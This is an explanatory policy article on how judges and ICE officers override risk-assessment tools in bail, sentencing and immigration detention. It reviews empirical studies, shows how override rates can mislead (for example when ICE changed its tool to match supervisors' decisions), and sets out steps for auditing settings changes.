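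Researchers can estimate how many of Judge A's detainees would have failed if another judge sees similar people and releases more of them. Many courts assign judges by shift, so defendants are matched with judges largely by chance. Suppose Judge B receives another 1,000 people from the same pool and releases 900, of whom 126 (14%) fail. Judge B's release rate is 10 percentage points higher than Judge A's, and the failure rate is 4 points higher. Extending a straight line through the two judges' results gives a failure rate of 18% when everyone is released. That makes 180 failures per 1,000 people, so about 100 of them must have been among the 200 whom Judge A detained, which means she was good at picking out risky people. If Judge B's failure rate had been 10%, the estimate for Judge A's detainees would have been 20, the same as if she had chosen them at random.

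This method assumes that cases are assigned to judges almost at random and that the line stays straight beyond the observed judges' release rates. The second assumption is more plausible when some judges release almost everyone, because researchers then have to extend the line only a short way.

### Sixty-two judges compared with their tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied the method to bail decisions by 62 judges in 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own points-based tool, which scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and separately on the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants.

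Angelova and colleagues count a case as an override when the defendant's release or detention differed from the tool's recommendation. In their data, 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining went free and 12% of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail, for an overall override rate of 18%. A defendant who could not pay bail counts as detained, so some of the 12% may be people whom the judge expected to pay.

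A judge who releases more people than the tool advises may see more misconduct simply because she is more lenient. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of her defendants, the benchmark released the 85% with the lowest scores. The measure for each judge is

ΔM = M(judge) − M(tool),

where M(judge) is the misconduct rate among the people she released and M(tool) is the estimated rate among the people the benchmark would have released. A positive result means that the judge did worse than the tool.

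The first rate comes directly from court records. The second includes people whom the tool would have released but the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate it. They took everyone at or below a given score, plotted the 62 judges' release and misconduct rates for that group, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this at a series of score cut-offs until they had a benchmark for every judge's release rate. Without the comparison between judges, the share who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all or none of the detained people would have committed misconduct.

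Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have if it had chosen the same number of people to release, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. On average, misconduct was 2.4 points (about 15%) higher than it would have been with the tool's choices. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than a random draw, though with a wider margin of about 28 points. The version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted still gives the 90% figure.

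Among the people judges released, 15.9% failed. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the city had released everybody. The difference is within the margin of error, so the more cautious reading is that the judges' choice of whom to detain had little to do with risk. Taken literally, the figures imply that the people they detained were safer than the people they released.

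The judges had less information than many judges elsewhere. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which they held by video and usually finished in less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. Judges who hear from a defence lawyer, as Dane County's commissioners do, may have more information to add to a score, so the 90% figure might not hold in their courts.

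### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify these judges with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues put judges with at least a 90% estimated chance of doing worse than the tool in a weaker group and everyone else in a stronger group. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than the benchmark in the weaker group and 1.5 points lower in the stronger one. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well, so the difference was not just luck.

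The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores. They did not differ in experience, political affiliation or legal training, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

The judges differed mainly in how they used information that the tool ignored. Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though both facts did predict misconduct.

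The officers could also request an override, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. This fits the self-protective motives that officers in Virginia described to Riley. But the warnings behind these requests were sometimes useful, and the stronger judges made better use of them.

Weaker judges were also 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail. The report didn't include defendants' finances, so these judges had to guess who could pay. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. These conditions may have prevented some misconduct. If so, part of the stronger judges' advantage came from the conditions they set rather than from better choices about whom to release.

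The weaker judges also became harsher after a released defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by an average of 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate did not fall. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants hardly changed, which suggests that the extra detentions did little for public safety.

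Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and ability to pay, while the weaker ones gave more weight to race. The sample is small, but the answers are consistent with the court records. The researchers suggest teaching judges which facts matter and telling them how the people they released behaved. They also suggest building the useful facts into the tool, which would reduce the need for overrides.

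Studies of other professions, which Angelova and colleagues summarise, mostly suggest that overrides make decisions worse. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. When doctors departed from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, they usually had no measurable medical justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

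### When judges reject advice to release

An override can either free someone or jail them, and averages that combine the two can hide an important difference between them. In many courts, judges are stricter than the tool. In New York City, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), the tool recommended release without conditions for 79% of people charged with a violent felony from 2021 to 2023, but judges granted it to 25%.

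Anwar, Engberg and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, studied how judges respond to such advice in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (2024). They found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the advice more.

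Comparing everyone assigned to a judge, whether released or not, avoids the selective labels problem because no one's outcome is missing. The equal rates are still surprising, since people in jail have little opportunity to commit new crimes outside it. Perhaps the additional people released posed so little risk that detaining them would have prevented very little crime. Time in jail may also have made some people more likely to offend later by causing them to lose a job or a home.

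The comparison depends on both groups of judges receiving similar defendants. The area a judge represented helped predict whether the judge followed the tool, so differences between places could account for some of the result. Anwar and colleagues also found that judges who departed from the tool's advice often gave more weight than it did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. They conclude that if the stricter judges followed the tool more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities without making the public less safe.

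### A judge who did better than the tool

The results were different in Dane County, where researchers randomly chose half of the first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 to include a printout of the PSA scores and recommendation. Danser and colleagues reported in January 2024 that, among people with a score of 5 for new arrest, 45% got a signature bond with the printout and 58% without it. Most of that difference came from people who had to post cash bail of $500 or less instead. But across the whole trial, 28% of defendants in the printout group and 27% in the other group were arrested again.

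Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so for the rest, neither following nor overriding the tool could have changed the outcome.

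The trial tested whether seeing the tool's advice helped the judge make better decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used interim data on 1,891 of the trial's cases to ask whether the judge or the tool made better decisions. They calculated what the tool would have recommended even in cases where the judge never saw its advice. The table uses their counts to show how often the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation.

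| | Tool advised signature bond, judge set cash bail | Tool advised cash bail, judge gave signature bond |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the advice | 89 of 599 (15%) | 195 of 344 (57%) |
| Judge saw the advice | 70 of 613 (11%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |

The figures in the bottom row are close to the 12% and 54% in the mid-Atlantic city. The top row shows that most of this disagreement existed before the judge saw the tool's recommendation. The judge had a more lenient standard, and seeing the recommendation narrowed the gap a little.

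Random assignment also compensates for the missing outcomes, because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to two more such people in every hundred after seeing the advice, two fewer receive cash bail unnecessarily, even if nobody can tell who they are. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore measure how the advice changed both kinds of error, and found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions.

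The tool never decided a case alone, so the study could only calculate upper and lower limits for how it would have performed. The limits were informative partly because the tool was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed. In 357 cases the judge gave a signature bond where the tool advised cash bail, and how those people then behaved is known. The judge was harsher in only 159 cases, where the outcome on a signature bond is unknown. For missed hearings and new violent arrests, the tool alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge, mostly by advising cash bail for people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, although that result is from October 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

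One reason this judge did better than the tool, when most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse, is that the studies made different comparisons. Dane County's tool advised cash bail in 36% of the cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Most defendants stay out of trouble, so advising cash bail more often tends to produce more unnecessary bail. Angelova and colleagues' method would have removed this difference by comparing the judge with a tool that advised cash bail as often as the judge set it. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore have come from rejecting the county's strict recommendation table, rather than from greater skill at judging which defendants were riskier.

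The advantage also depends on how seriously a community takes each kind of error. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggests that the recommendations may be too severe unless a community considers missed hearings and new crimes serious enough. In a community that does, the judge's leniency would be less of an advantage.

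The Dane County result may also have arisen because the PSA seems to have predicted poorly there, which made it easier to outperform. One commissioner conducted most of the county's hearings, so the result may also reflect that person's skill. In a city where one judge in ten does better than the tool, a study of one judge could easily have reached the opposite conclusion from a study of all 62.

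### Goals other than preventing misconduct

All these studies measure decisions mainly by missed hearings and new arrests, but judges may also care about other things. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "omitted payoff" problem. For example, a judge may correctly predict that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend but jail them anyway as punishment for a serious crime. A researcher who looks only at reoffending will record this as a bad prediction.

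Virginia introduced a risk tool in 2003 to divert low-risk people from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, examined how judges used it. Judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, and its influence declined over time. They were more lenient than it recommended towards young defendants and towards people who were married or employed. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a tool that predicts reoffending rates them as higher risk, but a judge may consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old. Black defendants, however, received longer sentences than the tool recommended, which is hard to defend as mercy and may reflect bias.

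Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert people, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The overrides therefore worked against the legislature's main goal of keeping low-risk people out of prison, though they prevented a little crime. They may have prevented more than estimated, because the estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If Virginia's judges, like Judge A, were responding to warning signs that the score left out, releasing the people they imprisoned would have led to more crime than the study predicts.

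The objection is easier to answer for bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who detained people to punish them was breaking the rules. Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the weaker judges were pursuing some other goal. They repeated the comparison counting only missed hearings, only new arrests, or only new arrests for violence, and then weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results were similar each time, with 91% of judges doing worse than the tool on the weighted measure. At least 74% of judges also did worse than the tool within every group of defendants when the researchers split them by race, age, education or seriousness of charge.

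About a third of all judges had smaller racial gaps in release among people equally likely to commit misconduct than the tool would have produced. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so the less accurate ones were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

These tests can't rule out every humane reason for an override. Suppose a judge releases a single mother with a score of 5 and detains a man without children who has a score of 4. The release rate stays the same and the expected misconduct rises, so the judge looks less skilled, but she may have prevented more harm to a family than she risked. Research on bail decisions made without a tool suggests that such reasons don't explain all of judges' apparent errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 25% without jailing more people. The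 gains held up when they allowed for judges caring about defendants' jobs or marriages. Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges value and still estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic errors of prediction. Replacing judges' decisions where they made those errors improved results, but whether to replace all their decisions depended on how one weighed the competing goals.

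Overrides have done the clearest harm where judges jailed people whom a working tool recommended releasing. Those people lost their liberty, and RAND's comparison found no gain in safety. The best case for overrides is the Dane County judge, who spared people unnecessary cash bail. The evidence on racial equality is mixed, and none of these studies measures whether judges who act out of mercy, or to protect a family, achieve what they intend.

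None of this research justifies telling officials to follow a tool regardless of its settings. The comparison in the mid-Atlantic city measures how well a tool ranks people and is designed not to depend on where the threshold is set. A judge who agreed with the ranking but thought the threshold too strict would have a ΔM of zero, however many recommendations she overrode. Similarly, an ICE officer who released someone with low scores on both scales in 2018 would probably have been overriding a recommendation to detain, but the release would have been consistent with those scores.

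## What can an override rate show, and how does it mislead?

According to Koulish and Evans, ICE stated that it assessed the efficacy of its detention tool by how often officers overrode the tool's recommendations. This rate is easy to collect because the software already stores the recommendation and the final decision, and nobody has to wait to see whether a released person absconds. But an override rate measures only how often a tool and its users agree, and an operator can increase agreement by changing the tool.

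### The override rate as a target

The tool improved quickly by ICE's measure, the override rate. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* cites a 2015 Department of Homeland Security review that put the rate at nearly 22% in the tool's first year and 7.6% after the 2014 changes.

The causes of the early overrides help explain why the rate fell. Evans and Koulish found that in February 2013, when the rate was 25%, the largest cause was expedited removal, the fast procedure without a hearing. The tool recommended a bond for many people in that procedure, and supervisors detained them without one. By August ICE had changed the tool to recommend detention without bond for everyone in that procedure. Those overrides ended without any supervisor having to change a decision.

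The second cause was drunk driving. Some field offices never offered a bond for it, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that supervisors in some places might have to override the tool continually because of local policies like these. The tool's designers planned to check that it scored drunk driving according to ICE policy and to change the scores if necessary, but they didn't ask those offices to change their policies.

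National totals for the same month show which advice supervisors were rejecting. The percentages are rounded, so they don't add up to exactly 100.

| | Tool's output | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Refer to supervisor | 20% | – |

The tool recommended a bond in 33 of every 100 cases, but only 15 people got one. Supervisors must therefore have changed at least 18 bond recommendations per 100 cases, which is most of the overrides. We can learn almost nothing from the 25% override rate about how supervisors treated advice to release, because the tool gave that advice in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Most of the people they released could have come from the referrals, where no decision counts as an override.

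One stated aim of ICE's January 2014 revision of its tool was to reduce overrides. In New York, supervisors detained 60% of people without bond in both the year before the revision and the year after. If supervisors elsewhere were as consistent, the national override rate fell mainly because the tool's recommendations had become closer to what supervisors were already deciding. The revision's more lenient rules for people with families and clean records would have been part of this change, since supervisors had probably been releasing some of those people anyway.

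Frequent overrides can be a reason to revise a tool, because experienced staff may have noticed something the designers missed, and people who disagree with a tool every day may stop reading its advice. But ICE had adopted this tool to change custody decisions that a government study had found excessive. Copying those decisions into the scoring rules defeated that purpose, unless ICE had undisclosed evidence that the supervisors were right about who was dangerous or likely to flee.

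### Dissent under an unchanged tool

People's agreement with a tool can also change while the tool stays the same. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million ICE assessments made under 19 versions of the tool between 2012 and 2016. They measured "dissent", which includes officers' recorded objections as well as supervisors' overrides, so the dissent rate can exceed the share of final decisions that went against the tool's advice.

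Officer dissent fell from 30% to just over 15% under version 2.3 in the year after the 2012 presidential election. It rose from about 4% to almost 14% under version 6.3 as the 2016 election approached. The scoring rules didn't change within a version, so the same facts would have produced the same recommendation. Dissent must have changed either because staff behaved differently or because ICE was arresting different people.

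The first change may have been due to officers getting used to new software. That can't explain the second, which Koulish and Calvo attribute partly to politics. ICE officers had sued the Obama administration over its enforcement policies in 2012, and their union endorsed Donald Trump on 26 September 2016. Over the 44 days around the endorsement, officers dissented in 26% of cases that the tool rated a low risk to public safety. On the two days after the endorsement, they dissented in 43.5% and 53.1% of these cases.

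The size of that jump is uncertain. The paper's statistical model of the same weeks puts dissent in low-risk cases at 7.4%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The model does find that the endorsement had an effect, but the effect is only just statistically significant. A less dramatic pattern also suggests that dissent depends on more than the danger a person poses. Under version 6.3, officers dissented more on Thursdays and less on Fridays, though changes in workload or the mix of arrests over the week might explain this.

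The overall rate also hid a change in what officers objected to.

| Version | Dissent, low public safety risk | Dissent, high public safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3 | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Dissent fell in both groups, which looks like growing acceptance but hides a change in which cases officers objected to. Officers using version 2.3 objected to low-risk cases less than twice as often as to high-risk ones, while officers using version 6.3 did so about twelve times as often. Those using version 6.3 had almost stopped objecting to high-risk cases, but still objected to a fifth of low-risk ones.

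Koulish and Calvo split the gap between the two groups into a part explained by recorded differences, such as flight risk and the office's caseload, and a remainder they call punitive bias. The remainder was 4.7 percentage points of a 14.9-point gap under version 2.3, and 9.9 points of an 18.6-point gap under version 6.3. "Bias" is a strong word for the remainder, because it also includes anything officers knew that the database didn't record, such as what a person told them in an interview. Because flight risk counted too, a low public safety rating didn't always lead to a release recommendation, so some of these objections may have been to other recommendations.

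The 2021 version of *The Human Factor* concludes that larger gaps of this kind led to more punitive scoring rules. ICE's memo supports that account for January 2014. The evidence is weaker for February 2015, when ICE was also adding new presidential priorities to the tool and might have made the same changes even if every officer had agreed with the old version.

### New York in the spring of 2017

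The clearest case of a misleading fall in the override rate comes from ICE's New York office. In February 2017, when the homeland security secretary issued new orders, staff there were overriding about 15% of the tool's recommendations for people with a low public safety risk, according to Koulish and Evans. By May they were overriding almost 40%. In June ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, and the rate quickly dropped.

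The office went on detaining nearly all low-risk people, so the override rate alone could wrongly suggest that ICE had fixed a faulty tool and regained its officers' confidence. In May, a supervisor who detained a low-risk person had to override a release recommendation and explain why, but in July the same decision either matched the tool's advice or settled a referral, and needed no explanation. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) points out that officers now had to override the tool to release someone. The Intercept reports on an analysis by NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, in which the tool recommended detention without bond for 53% of low-risk people between 2013 and 2017, and for 97% between June 2017 and September 2019.

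Koulish and Evans argue that the spring's overrides helped cause the June revision. The timing fits, and ICE had revised the tool to reduce overrides before. But the secretary's orders could have caused both the overrides and the revision. If so, ICE would have removed the release recommendation even if its New York staff had never complained.

### How referrals can bring the rate to zero

An operator can eliminate overrides without having the tool recommend detention. If a tool recommends releasing 1,000 people and officers detain 400 of them, the override rate is 40%. The operator could then have the tool refer those 400 cases to supervisors and recommend release only for the other 600. If the supervisors detain the same 400 people and officers release the rest, the override rate falls to zero.

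No real operator could pick out those 400 people in advance, but it could get close by using a fact that officers care about. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people have a drug conviction, and officers detain 350 of them and 50 of the rest. The operator can refer everyone with a drug conviction.

| | Release recommended | Referred | Overrides | Override rate | People detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
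| Original tool | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 40% | 400 |
| Refers exactly the 400 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 400 |
| Refers all drug convictions | 500 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 400 |

In the last row the override rate has fallen by three-quarters, and the operator could truthfully report that officers now accept nine out of ten recommendations. Readers would see the change if the operator also reported that supervisors detained 350 of the 500 people whose cases the tool referred, or 70%.

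ICE did something very similar in January 2014, when the woman with the cocaine conviction went from a release recommendation to a referral.

Referrals can also hide leniency. In the same revision, ICE replaced a recommendation to detain with a referral for some vulnerable people who had returned after an earlier removal. Supervisors could then release them without an override, which may have helped people fleeing persecution, but ICE's override figures would no longer count those releases.

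### Explanations for a low or high rate

The same rate can have several causes, and they call for different responses. An overseer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

| Rate | Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The tool suits the cases | Officials who haven't seen the advice make the same decisions, with good outcomes |
| Low | Officials defer to the tool | Decisions change when the recommendation changes, although the cases are alike |
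| Low | Officials are under pressure to agree | Supervisors reverse overrides, or overrides increase once staff no longer need approval |
| Low | The operator fitted the tool to its users | The rate falls with a new version while decisions stay the same |
| High | The tool is poor | Outcomes support the overrides across many offices and kinds of case |
| High | Officials oppose the policy behind the tool | The rate follows political events while the tool and the cases stay the same |
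| High | Officials know something the tool doesn't | Overrides cluster around relevant facts that the tool leaves out, and outcomes support them |

Several explanations can be true at once. Hausman's findings about ICE after June 2017, for example, suggest both deference among officers and pressure from their supervisors.

ICE's later figures are an example of very rare overrides in a public service. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officials released only 3% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining. HSToday reports that, of the 11,754 people released, 11,608 had a high flight risk and 328 a high risk to public safety. Some had both. Officials may have trusted the tool's judgement of danger but not its judgement of flight, perhaps because they knew about family ties that the score undervalued. Checking this would require the share of all 339,478 people with a recommendation to detain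 who had a high flight risk. If nearly all of them did, officials may instead have paid no attention to the difference between the two scores.

The written reasons might have answered the question, but most of the releases the inspector general sampled lacked a sufficient reason. Nobody at ICE had the job of reading them either. The office that oversaw the assessment process disbanded in January 2017, and ICE didn't give the responsibility to anyone else.

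A very high override rate for medical alerts can be harmless or dangerous. For example, hospital software might warn each of two doctors about risky drug combinations 100 times in a week. In 95 cases the patient has taken the combination safely for years, and in five the danger is new. One doctor dismisses the 95 routine warnings and acts on the other five. The second, worn down by the routine warnings, dismisses 90 of them and all five of the serious ones. Both have an override rate of 95%. The hospital can tell them apart only by counting overrides separately for each kind of warning and checking what happened to the patients. It would also learn that most of its warnings, though accurate, were of no use to either doctor.

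### Judges who never look

An override rate can mislead if officials haven't read the advice. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in July 2020. The tool gives each defendant 0 to 18 points for factors such as age and earlier convictions. For defendants rated low or high risk, it prints "Additional Information" on the sentencing form, a recommendation to get more background on them, usually through a pre-sentence report. For everyone else, it prints "NA".

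Only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. Some didn't know where on the form to find it. One judge didn't believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk assessment than most, so use across the state may be even lower.

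Some of the judges habitually ordered a pre-sentence report after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. Suppose the tool recommends getting more information in 40 cases, and two judges never look at its recommendations. The judge who always orders a report will have an override rate of 0%, and the one who never does will have a rate of 100%.

A comparison with earlier practice can show whether a tool changed judges' decisions. The state's sentencing commission found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports after it introduced the tool. In the Dane County trial, which allowed a better check, most of the judge's disagreement with the tool existed before the judge saw its advice.

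Some of the Pennsylvania judges had a good reason not to follow the recommendation. A pre-sentence report can take 60 days or more, so ordering one could mean weeks of extra jail for a low-risk defendant who would otherwise have received a minor sentence. Other judges found that the reports contained little they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. The commission had also removed the parts of the tool that critics most disliked, including the display of the risk score, and several judges said they would have preferred to see the risk level.

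In September 2026, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page listed the tool as in effect since 2020. The commission's *Reports and Publications* page includes a revalidation. A new test of whether the scores predict reconviction would be useful, but it can't show whether judges have started reading the form.

### What an overseer should ask for

The most useful single document is a table showing how often each of the tool's outputs was followed by each final decision, in both counts and percentages. For the first version of ICE's tool, it would have had four rows, for release, bond, detention without bond and referral, and three columns for the supervisors' decisions. It would let an overseer see how often supervisors chose a harsher or more lenient outcome than the tool advised, and what happened to the people whose cases it referred. Referrals need their own row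 and shouldn't be in the total from which the operator calculates its override rate. If they are, referring more cases will lower the rate and make users seem more satisfied with the tool.

The operator should provide this table separately for each version of the tool and each month. ICE could have done so, because its database records the version used in every case. Koulish and Calvo used that record to show that the rate of dissent had changed even though the rules had not. If overrides drop in the same month as a new version is released, the overseer should ask whether decisions changed too.

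Figures for each office would have shown the different policies on drunk driving, which a national average concealed. Figures for each group matter because officials can treat two groups in opposite ways and still override at the same rate. If officials override 200 of 1,000 recommendations in each of two ethnic groups, the rate is 20% for both. But they may have released 200 people in one group against advice to detain, and detained 200 in the other against advice to release.

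Three more counts would fill the remaining gaps: people whom staff never assessed, objections by front-line officers that a supervisor rejected, and cases in which the official opened the recommendation before deciding. Software can log the last automatically, although an official may open a recommendation without reading it.

An overseer should also avoid making any of these figures a target for staff. Virginia's pretrial officers, for instance, found ways around their 15% ceiling on overrides. Pruss describes research on police officers and legal professionals who feared that new software would monitor their performance and responded by stalling or by entering data that made the system useless. If pretrial officers did the same to keep their override rates down, they would damage the records an overseer needs to tell whether the tool works.

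## How can an auditor tell what settings and overrides did?

When detention rises after an operator updates a decision aid, the cause may be the new settings, harsher decisions by officials, or a change in whom police arrest. An auditor can separate these explanations in six steps, most of which require knowing exactly when the settings changed.

| Step | Record needed | What the auditor loses without it |
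|---|---|---|
| State the intended function as a testable claim | The operator's statements to legislators, courts and the public | A fixed standard to judge the tool by |
| Obtain the settings log and every version | Dated rules, points, thresholds and tables, with the author and reason for each change | The dates of small changes, and the reasons for all of them |
| Replay fixed cases | A working copy of each version, or rules complete enough to apply by hand | The effect of the settings apart from changes in who enters the system |
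| Cross-tabulate recommendations and final decisions | Both for every case, with the version number | How officials respond to each kind of recommendation |
| Look for jumps at change dates | The dates of each assessment and decision, and basic facts about each person | Evidence that the new version caused decisions to change |
| Read a sample of override reasons | The written reasons and the case files | Why officials disagreed |

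### Stating a claim that could fail

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* says an audit judges evidence against a specified claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria.

That 2026 paper uses an image classifier as its example, but its approach also suits a detention tool. An auditor could test the claim that ICE's tool recommends release for at least 90% of the people it rates low risk on both scales, whereas "The tool supports sound decisions" is too vague to test.

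*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), a statement for a lawsuit, tabulates 20,433 decisions from ICE's New York office. These are his figures for people with low scores on both scales. His totals for some years differ slightly from those of Koulish and Evans.

| Year | People | Tool: release | Tool: detain | Tool: refer | Finally detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 95 | 0 | 66 |
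| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 96 | 1 | 116 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 44 | 1 | 94 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 31 | 0 | 66 |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 24 | 72 | 208 |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 19 | 144 | 158 |
| 2019, to September | 70 | 0 | 8 | 62 | 67 |

The tool does not meet the claim in any year, including the four before ICE removed the release recommendation. ICE could reply that many of these people were in mandatory detention or had returned after a removal, and that its rules recommended detaining them regardless of their scores. Excluding them may be fair, but the auditor should decide that before seeing the results, because otherwise the operator can keep narrowing the scope until the tool passes.

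The purpose an auditor judges the tool against matters just as much. An auditor who judged it by ICE's February 2015 guide, which matched recommendations to enforcement priorities, might find that it worked perfectly.

### Obtaining the log and every version

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that links technical changes to the decisions behind them. For each approval, the log records the person responsible, the reason, the systems covered and any conditions. They designed it for language models, but a points-based tool needs the same information.

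Their log also makes tampering visible. Each entry carries a short code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An operator could still hide a change by recomputing the whole chain, so it helps to deposit the codes with an outside body. The codes can't reveal a change that nobody logged. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that a log establishes the order of events but not their causes.

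The public archive of ICE's records is a useful model of what to request. According to Evans and Koulish, it holds the business rules, a spreadsheet of their values, memos about revisions and the staff training course. The legal settlement also required the government to certify that it had found and produced everything in certain categories. An auditor should ask for the same certification. Without it, a missing validation study could mean that the study was never done or that the operator withheld it.

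The log has to give the exact date of each change. ICE introduced new versions of its tool on 11, 12 and 13 January 2014, and monthly statistics would merge all three. Evans and Koulish grouped the 19 versions into three periods, which makes the history easier to follow but would hide the effect of a small change.

### Replaying fixed cases

In a replay, the auditor runs the same facts through successive versions of the tool and notes where the recommendation changes. Any difference must then come from the settings. Anyone can do this by hand for ICE's tool, using the published rules.

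The table below follows four invented people, none of them in mandatory detention. Two are the driver and the woman with the cocaine conviction. The third, the recent arrival, is a woman with no criminal record who crossed the border in February 2014 and has lived at one address for a year with her husband, who isn't a citizen. The fourth is a man who has been in the country since 2005 and has enough community ties to count as a low flight risk throughout. His only public safety points come from suspected gang membership.

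| Person | July 2012 rules | January 2014 rules | February 2015 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Release | Supervisor | Release |
| Woman with cocaine conviction | Release | Supervisor | Supervisor (probably) |
| Recent arrival | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Man with suspected gang membership | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain without bond |

Three of the four people got different recommendations from the second and third versions, but a count of releases would not show this because each version recommends one release. A replay can also apply rules to people whose cases they could never have covered, such as the 2012 rules to someone who arrived in 2014.

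Invented cases help an auditor find which rules changed, especially in pairs that differ by one fact or fall on either side of a threshold. They can't show how many people a change affected, so the auditor should also replay a random sample of real cases. Auditors can sometimes work without the operator's software. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net rebuilt the family benefits agency's fraud-detection model from limited information in 2023 and tested it on invented profiles.

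In June 2017, ICE changed both its flight-risk scores and its recommendations. Hausman's 2025 study could not separate the effects of the two changes, but a replay could help do so. An auditor with both versions could combine the new scores with the old recommendation table, then the old scores with the new table, and count how many recommendations each change altered. The replay would not show how officers reacted to seeing a higher score.

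Replays also miss changes in what staff enter, because they start from facts already in the database. ICE's training playbook describes people in ordinary prose and lists the entries an officer should make for each. To detect such changes, an auditor could give the same descriptions to staff in several offices and compare their entries, or compare the recommended entries in successive editions of the playbook.

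### Splitting a change in detention

Once the auditor has cross-tabulated recommendations and final decisions for each version, a short formula links them to the detention rate:

D = Σ P(r) × P(detain | r)

Here D is the share of people detained, and the sum runs over every possible recommendation r. P(r) is the share of cases that receive recommendation r, and P(detain | r) is the share of those cases that end in detention. The operator's settings largely determine P(r), and officials determine P(detain | r).

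Suppose an agency changes its settings with the following results.

| Recommendation | Share of cases before | Detained before | Share of cases after | Detained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 30% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Refer | 30% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Detain | 40% | 99% | 90% | 98% |

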